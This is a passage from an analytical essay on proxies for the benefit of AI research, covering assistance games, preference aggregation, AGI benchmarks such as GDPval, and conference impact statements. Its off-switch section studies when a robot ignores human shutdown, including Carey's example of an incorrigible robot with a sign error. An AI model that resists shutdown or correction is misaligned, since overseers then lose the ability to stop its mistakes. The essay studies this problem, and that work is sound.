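which stays above zero until *e* reaches about 43%. But if the assistant thinks that the plan is 95% likely to be good, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. It stops asking once it expects the family to be wrong more than about 10% of the time. A robot that was certain would not tolerate any error at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that if human rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

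A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing anything useful to propose, and this gets worse as the number of available actions grows.

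*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything that matters. Even a rational human may then stop a good plan because they lack a relevant fact, and the robot has to allow for this as it would for a lapse of judgement.

### When the robot's model is wrong

People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, but the theorem assumes there are no such mistakes. Carey (2017) raised this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using the example of a robot that can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the risky path's value as 2 + 52*θ*. The risky path then looks better for either value of *θ*, so the robot takes it whatever the human says. In half of these cases, or 5%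 overall, *θ* is 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever strategy they adopt.

An off switch that the robot can ignore does not help. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe path and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid any situation where the switch works. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately from the rest of the system and the robot would have no incentive to remove.

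In one reply, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot follow orders for a trial period while predicting them. If it predicts badly, its model is probably wrong, and it should obey permanently. Carey answered with a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one that resembles it. It predicts perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action forever. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey did. It is a feature if the robot's model is right, but a person reaching for the switch has no time to check. *Human Control* (2023) proves that assistance-game robots shut down when they should if four conditions hold. Two of these, that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the robot knows whatever the human has observed, are hard to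 guarantee.

A bad prior can do similar damage without any bug. In an example by Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. If its belief in the first shape was *b*, it becomes

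2*b* / (1 + *b*)

A belief of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this whenever *b* is below one third.

Lazarski and Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it, as with the staple and the paperclip. Someone who wanted the second shape would have built upwards to make that clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first. The person can then convey any goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand, provided that each goal has a move that can signal it. The method does not correct a sign error like Carey's.

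A harder problem is that behaviour does not separate preferences from mistakes. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even if a machine favours simpler explanations, it cannot rule out that people systematically choose what they like least. The paper proposes that machines assume people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. This seems sensible, but the validity of the measure then depends on that assumption about human psychology.

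Continued learning, which Marklund and colleagues proposed as a safeguard, does not remove this problem. If a robot's model of how behaviour reflects preferences is wrong, further observation may only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

### Assistance games in practice

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that humans are rational, but experiments still involved fewer than 20 possible goals.

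Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose one for each mistake. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since most of its early guesses lost points. The team's algorithm, AssistanceZero, instead learns to predict the house and the person's next actions, then searches ahead through possible moves as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. Its training required a model of human builders, which the team based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

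With a simulated builder, the pair completed about 90% of the house or slightly more in each condition, but the builder had to do more of the work in some conditions than in others.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When participants broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often inferred the mistake and removed others like them.

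This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour. However, the researchers supplied the goal themselves, as a blueprint, so they could score the result exactly. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a human with a task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The judge would be a proxy like any other, and training would put optimisation pressure on it.

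*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models that must decide whether to ask a question or proceed with the task. The method lists several things the user might mean and simulates the user's answers to a possible question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

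*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with proven performance for assistance games that repeat many times. In the long run, the human and the assistant together earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The assistant does not see the human's preferences, but it does see the reward after every round, so the guarantee applies only where somebody can already measure benefit.

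### Adding up many people's preferences

Most AI systems affect more than one person, so the first of the five tests, whose benefit counts, requires some way to combine preferences. The usual starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. Suppose that each person maximises expected utility, that the machine does too, and that all of them share the same beliefs about the world. If the machine also prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone does, its utility function must be a weighted sum:

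*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who did not know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

Equal weights mean little without a common scale. Suppose an AI system could switch a street to night deliveries. Two shopkeepers would each gain 1, and a resident whose sleep would suffer would lose 3. The total is −1, so the system keeps deliveries in the daytime. But utility functions of this kind only represent a person's choices, and halving every number in the resident's function leaves those choices unchanged. The total is then 1 + 1 − 1.5 = +0.5, so the system switches to night deliveries. The resident's choices can't show which scale is right, so choosing one requires a moral judgement about how to compare people.

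Developers combine preferences anyway when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on many people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by rank and ignores how strongly anyone feels. The result also depends on what raters are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but answer differently if asked whether such a model should exist. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority will approve of output that harms Jewish readers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest sometimes giving the people most affected more weight, or even a veto.

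The machine in an assistance game also needs behaviour to learn from. People not yet born provide none, and animals cannot correct a machine's plans. If beneficial intelligence should serve every being that matters morally, someone has to specify the interests of future people and animals directly.

### Whether getting what one prefers is a benefit

Even for one person, satisfied preferences can be a poor measure of benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman whose family never let her study may say she doesn't want to. An assistant that takes her at her word satisfies her preferences completely, even if studying would benefit her.

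An assistant could also change what people want into something easier to provide. The original assistance game cannot represent this, because *θ* never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so their guarantee does not cover an assistant that influences what its user wants. They also prove fundamental limits to learning when an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds.

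Ill-informed preferences are easier to handle, since a machine can aim to satisfy a person's informed preferences instead. This works for a patient who refuses a drug because of a false rumour, but not for a person whose values have changed, because neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. Some options may also not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, which a single score for each option cannot represent.

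"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role, and should treat preferences only as evidence about people's values. A good assistant admits uncertainty, does not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, lets its user's values develop without steering them, and refuses to harm others. RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. When a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its standards, since it is easier to agree on rules for a self-driving car than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

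This is persuasive as an account of how AI systems should behave, but less so as a definition of benefit, since an assistant could meet every standard of its role and still do little good for anyone. When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to estimate those norms, which again requires inferring what people want.

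Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to institutions. A system that faithfully serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with what other people value, so they propose aligning AI systems and institutions together. They also want richer models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing wants. Their proposal addresses a gap in the two-player game but makes measurement harder, because a funder would have to assess the institution as well as the AI system.

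The best argument for preferences is that every alternative gives someone else authority over what is good for a person. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that the final criterion of what is good for someone can only be what that person wants. This argument is especially strong when one company's model advises hundreds of millions of people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing, but it also warns against paternalism. It proposes that users decide what the system aims at. For example, one user could authorise an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals, while another could choose one that simply follows instructions. That decision is itself a preference, so even a theory of flourishing relies on preferences to settle who has authority.

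This argument supports treating preferences as a limit on what others may do to a person, but it does not show that preferences measure how well the person's life is going. A patient has the right to refuse treatment, but refusing does not make them healthier. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to respect this limit without guessing at anyone's goals. The method trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the human, whether or not the human makes them well.

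### Choosing between projects

Preference satisfaction meets the third of the five tests in part, since it distinguishes some research from work on general capability. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they used more reasoning. Laidlaw and colleagues' imitator, which learned from an expert human, saved the builder only 4 actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. A funder who wants assistants that find out what their users want therefore has some reason to pay for that research specifically.

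Choosing between causes is much harder. Programmers produce a detailed record of corrections every working day, while a child with malaria in a village without a clinic produces almost none, so a funder who counted satisfied preferences would mostly count those of people who already use software. The funder could reasonably plan to drop a programming assistant if its users still had to correct it as often after a year, but could not use the same figures to decide whether to spend the money on mosquito nets instead.

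## General capability as the proxy: AGI as the goal of research

A funder who cannot tell whether a programming assistant or a mosquito net does more good could instead fund general capability, which is a model's ability across many kinds of task, whatever people use it for. Taken to its conclusion, this policy makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) the goal of research. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that can do nearly any mental work people can do. Researchers already measure general capability in detail with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so it would be convenient if those scores could serve as a proxy for benefit.

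### The case for undirected research

One general model can serve many purposes, including some that no funder would have thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, lists the model's scores on research mathematics, health, mechanical design, office work and reading printed string quartets. On the string quartet test, the company's previous model scored 0.19 out of a maximum of 1, and this one scored 0.84. Music libraries can now use AI that reads sheet music, even though few charities would pay for it.

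Benefits are also hard to foresee. OpenAI announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers along with the model. The Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that in December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. None of these results has an obvious use, but number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers used it to build the kind of encryption that protects online payments. A panel ranking proposals by expected benefit in 1950 would probably have put number theory near the bottom.

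Directed programmes can also back the wrong method. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, was out of favour for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand. A funder in the 1980s with a sensible measure of near-term benefit might well have chosen expert systems too, since they had paying customers.

In medicine, the evidence for general capability as a proxy is impressive but mixed. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. General language models made such a system possible, but it was built by a team that set out to improve diagnosis, so directed research deserves some of the credit.

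The same general gains also help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A funder of general capability pays for both helpful and harmful skills and cannot choose the proportions.

These arguments also support variety in research more than they support pursuing AGI. Number theory and deep learning survived because a few people could pursue them with few resources while everyone else worked on other things. A race to build the most general model concentrates most of the field's computing power on one approach, and the same kind of concentration led to the expert systems mistake.

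### What a capability score measures

Raising general capability makes sense as a goal only if there is one thing to raise. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish researchers who treat intelligence as a single capacity, whom they call realists, from pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities that nobody can rank on one scale. The best-known realist definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

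Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*_μ *V*_μ(*π*)

Here *π* is the system, *V*_μ(*π*) is how well it does in environment *μ*, and *w*_μ is that environment's weight. The sum runs over all environments.

The choice of weights can change which model counts as more intelligent. Suppose the only two environments are teaching fractions and finding flaws in software. Model A scores 0.9 on teaching and 0.3 on flaws, while model B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B is more intelligent, by 0.65 to 0.60. If teaching gets a weight of 0.7 and flaws 0.3, A is more intelligent, by 0.72 to 0.59. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, which is mathematically elegant but unrelated to what people need.

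Pluralists would not add up the scores. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, so pluralists see little sense in asking whether an ant navigates better than a forest animal. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this view, which is that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

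Benchmark data has not settled whether general capability is a single ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capability. A model's rank on one reasoning test often predicted its rank on a knowledge test at least as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning tests, which would be unexpected if the two kinds of test measured different things. A realist could take this as a sign of one underlying ability. But the study also found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same format for scoring answers, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Some of the apparent generality may therefore come from how people build the tests.

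Many benchmarks would have trouble passing the second of the five tests even if they only had to measure what they are named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 522, which 29 expert reviewers then read. The reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

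| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Since 47.8% of the definitions were contested, only about 41% of all the benchmarks had one that most researchers would accept. The choice of questions was also a problem. Some benchmarks borrow problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose easy numbers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

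These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Its judgement of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is probably the most useful part for a funder. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and less clearly so for "logical reasoning". It was never meant to measure whether a model that scores well does anybody any good.

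### Six traps in AGI as a goal

Even a perfect measure of capability would not settle whether the field should aim for it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that it should not and describes six traps that stop researchers from choosing good goals.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
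|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | News reports and research papers write about "AGI" as if everyone agreed on its meaning |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can test | A paper treats a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice between values as a technical one | Definitions of "universal intelligence" do not discuss the social goals built into them |
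| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal, whatever its merits | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone hard decisions | Engineers cannot test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it for any environment |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Image recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and still did so more than eight years after the first report |

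All six problems occur elsewhere in AI research, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that talk of AGI makes them worse. Their claim is most convincing for value-neutrality, as the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula show, and for the goal lottery. An example of the goal lottery is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work. That definition suits a company that sells AI to businesses, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see little scientific or social reason for the whole field to adopt it.

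Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of trying to escape the lottery with a better benchmark. The ARC series is made up of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its creator, François Chollet, has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can write such puzzles any more. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expected ARC to become another score to chase. The best model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, scored 7.8% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. About two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, with somewhat different settings that OpenAI says did not target the test. That may well be a large advance in learning unfamiliar tasks, but the benchmark can now measure almost no further progress.

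The charge of bad science has held up less well. A proof's correctness does not depend on how anyone defines AGI, and the results of 2026 are not hype. However, the invariant subspace problem is a highly specific research goal, which fits the first recommendation of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, that goals be specific. Their second recommendation is pluralism, meaning that the field should have many goals, pursue each in many ways, and spread its computing power more evenly among them. The third is to involve more people in setting goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and people affected by the results.

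Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider at length the opposing view that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. In 2023, for example, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed ranking systems by levels, much as engineers do for self-driving cars, and acknowledged the disagreements over what AGI means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that such work avoids some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids them all.

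Their first reply is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This won't persuade anyone who wants a unifying goal. Their second and better reply is that researchers cannot control what "AGI" suggests to everyone else, however carefully they define it, and that interested parties can use the term to promise paradise or threaten disaster to get more money and power. Their third is that technology exists for people, and those who pursue AGI tend to lose sight of them.

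### Whether "benefit" falls into the same traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer that the field have no single goal, but say that if it must have one, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This closely resembles the first Asilomar principle, and it looks vulnerable to the illusion of consensus. Patrick Lin makes the same complaint about the word "beneficial" that they make about AGI. A company that sells software to replace clerks and a union that represents the clerks could both endorse the goal of benefiting human beings.

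"Benefit" can also create a generality debt, because a laboratory that promises to benefit everyone can put off saying whom it will benefit first. The fallback also mentions only humans, which excludes animals and any other beings that may matter morally. But it avoids the trap of value-neutrality, since hardly anyone mistakes "benefit" for a technical term.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have an answer to this objection, although they do not present it as one. They object to hiding disagreement about a concept, but they do not think contested concepts are bad in themselves. Disagreement about what privacy means, for example, has helped the concept adapt as technology changes. Under their first recommendation, a project would have to state whom it will help and how, and there are well-established methods for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients. Pluralism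 allows another project to use a different idea of benefit. Where the public has to settle on one, they want everyone to be able to take part, dissent, and hold developers to account.

Specific goals work quite well for a single project. If a foundation says that its tutor should help pupils understand mathematics, a trial can show if it has failed. The problem returns when the foundation has to choose between projects, because each has its own definition of success, and specific goals don't show how much learning mathematics is worth compared with preventing a case of malaria. An inclusive process could settle that with some authority, but this would not make the choice valid, since even a fair assembly could vote for a tutor that teaches nothing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe democratic ideals but not a procedure, so a laboratory that fully agreed with them would still have to decide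 who should take part.

### GDPval and the value of work

Economic value may offer a way round this, because prices already compare very different things. In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product, the standard measure of a country's output. Its scores have been presented as a measure of both benefit and general capability. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) connects the benchmark with the company's mission and presents it as a way to report how AI can "help people in the real world". In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, who led the work, described it as a key way to measure progress towards AGI.

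*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to real work in its design than most benchmarks. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These occupations have the largest total wages in those sectors among occupations where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. In one task, an audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

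For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model.

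More recent scores come mainly from an adapted version run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and brought in a panel of AI models as judges. On the usual Elo formula, a competitor with a lead of *D* points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,494 on this version, 494 points above the professionals' rating. That lead implies that the judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 94% of the time, compared with 84.9% wins and ties on the original measure. The difference is a reason to check whether AI judges favor AI work, but it does not prove that they do, because the two set-ups differ in several ways.

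The current version fixes the score of an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, and the next two models are within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. The comparison was originally with human professionals, but it is now largely between models, and other models judge the results.

Presentation probably accounts for some of the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) pointed out that models did much worse on plain text than on formatted files, and suggested that neat layout may sway graders even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it, among other things, to check its layouts and be less wordy. This gain is legitimate, since clients benefit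 from readable slides, but it shows that a developer can raise the score without making the model better at accountancy.

The larger omissions concern benefit. GDPval covers only work on a computer, and its prompts supply all the context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A more serious problem for the first of the five tests is that GDPval uses wages to choose which occupations to include and to price each task. Seven hours of work is therefore worth $420 in an occupation that pays $60 an hour and $140 in one that pays $20, regardless of how much the work benefits anyone. A woman who spends the same seven hours arranging care for her father would add nothing to the total, because nobody pays her.

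GDPval also does not record who gains. If a model does an accountant's work, the savings may go to the client, the accountant's employer or the company that sells the model, and the accountant may lose their job. The benchmark does not count side effects either. An attractive brochure for a bad investment could easily win its comparison, because the graders judge the document and nobody checks what happens to the people who invest.

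General capability scores affect decisions, since companies use them to choose models and decide what to build next. They fail the third of the five tests almost by definition, because undirected research raises them. But they can give a funder a baseline. Suppose that a specialised tutor raises test scores by six points compared with no tutor, and that an ordinary general model raises them by five. The foundation is then paying for a gain of only one point. If next year's general model raises test scores by seven points, the specialised tutor will no longer offer any gain over it.

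The best reported GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in about seven months, so the baseline can move this much during a single grant. A foundation that expects it to keep rising has good reason to fund work that a better model won't do by itself, such as getting the tutor into schools with poor internet connections or running a trial to see whether pupils learn from it.

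## Benefit as declared by researchers: impact statements and "AI for social good"

After a foundation sets aside the work that the next general model will do anyway, it still has to choose among the remaining projects. The easiest way is to ask the researchers, who know their own work best. The foundation then uses their declarations as its proxy for benefit, so a project counts as beneficial because the people running it say it is. Researchers make such declarations in the impact statements that conferences ask for, and when they describe their work as "AI for social good".

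### What researchers wrote before anyone asked

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) looked at what researchers present as valuable when nobody requires them to mention society. A team of six read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, covering more than 3,500 sentences. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

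The most common values were performance (96% of papers), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% of the papers that promoted efficiency did so for the sake of needing few resources. More often, the aim was to use larger models or more data.

The team also graded how well each paper linked its work to a need in society.

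| Link to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of a need | 68% |
| A need, but no argument that the work meets it | 17% |
| A need and some argument | 11% |
| A need and a rigorous argument | 4% |

Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it and one discussed it. The 98 included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. Pairs of readers graded 40% of the papers, and their agreement was substantial on both scales (kappas of 0.60 and 0.79).

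These figures describe only what researchers wrote, and a paper that mentions only accuracy may still have helped a hospital. The sample probably also understates how often researchers in the field mentioned benefits. Researchers in every application area cite general methods, so the most cited papers are likely to be those furthest from any particular use. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers because they shape what other researchers aim for.

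"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" also argues that the dominant values tend to centralise power. For example, a field that prizes performance on very large datasets favours whoever can afford to collect them. In its sample, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. The argument is plausible, but the study did not measure who gained from the research.

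Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer papers. In the nearest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues used word lists to detect ten values, including "societal implications", in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI-related fields expressed seven of the ten more often over time. But Jiang and colleagues analysed only abstracts and did not grade arguments about social need or harm. Birhane and colleagues had tested automatic labelling and found that it missed values expressed indirectly. It is therefore unclear whether researchers discuss society more in the most influential papers of the 2020s than in those of 2018 and 2019.

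### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed using peer review to make researchers confront the harm their work might do. NeurIPS introduced a similar measure in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject papers on ethical grounds, which left people unsure how much the statements mattered.

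*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Researchers opted out in about 10% of papers. The rate was 25% in theory and 2% in applications, roughly what one would hope for if people were answering honestly.

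The statements tended to emphasise benefits more than harms. On average they contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and about twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since a sentence about helping doctors may contain no positive word. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), a closer reading of 300 statements, supports the same conclusion. Some researchers listed only benefits, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described benefits at length and then added a sentence about possible military use.

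Vagueness was at least as common a problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, and hardly any were more precise than "immediate" or "in the long run". Efficiency was the most common type of impact, at 30%, but many researchers did not explain how it would benefit anyone. Only 6% of the statements mentioned jobs.

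Where the authors work also matters for the first of the five tests. Two thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, while ten had one in South America and three had one in Africa. A researcher in California can write sincerely about benefits to farmers in Malawi without anyone having asked those farmers.

The requirement got researchers to write about harm. Birhane and colleagues found no mention of harm in 98% of the papers they studied, whereas 80% of the 2020 statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". The samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a change this large is hard to explain by method alone.

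It is less clear that the change made the statements a better guide to benefit. A researcher who volunteered a paragraph on misuse in 2018 was probably unusually careful. Once everyone has to write the paragraph, its presence no longer identifies careful researchers, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The quality of a statement might still be informative, but statements took little effort even in 2020. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half less than one. A language model can now write a balanced and fluent statement in seconds.

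### From statements to checklists

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory broader impact section with a checklist, after researchers asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item was whether the paper discussed negative societal impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but researchers could fill it with more experiments.

Checklists seem to work best when the question is concrete. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers. The conference's 2021 checklist asked whether researchers had disclosed what they paid these workers and whether an ethics board had reviewed the study. Disclosure of payment rose sharply, but other disclosures did not increase significantly. Researchers can look up an hourly wage, but they usually have to guess how a new training method will affect society.

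The main conferences have since settled on different rules:

- *NeurIPS.* The checklist is compulsory, but NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 does not require a "broader impacts" section. The conference refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.
- *ICML.* ICML's *2026 Call For Papers* leaves impact statements outside the eight-page limit. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, researchers should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. The review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, also asks reviewers about societal impact.
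- *ICLR.* The International Conference on Learning Representations made its ethics statement optional in 2026, with ICLR suggesting one where a paper raises ethical questions. For 2027, ICLR requires a statement about the use of AI but only recommends one about ethics.
- *Computational linguistics.* ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the field's main conferences, expects a discussion of positive or negative impacts as well as a checklist. Since 2025 the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper, under a rule in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

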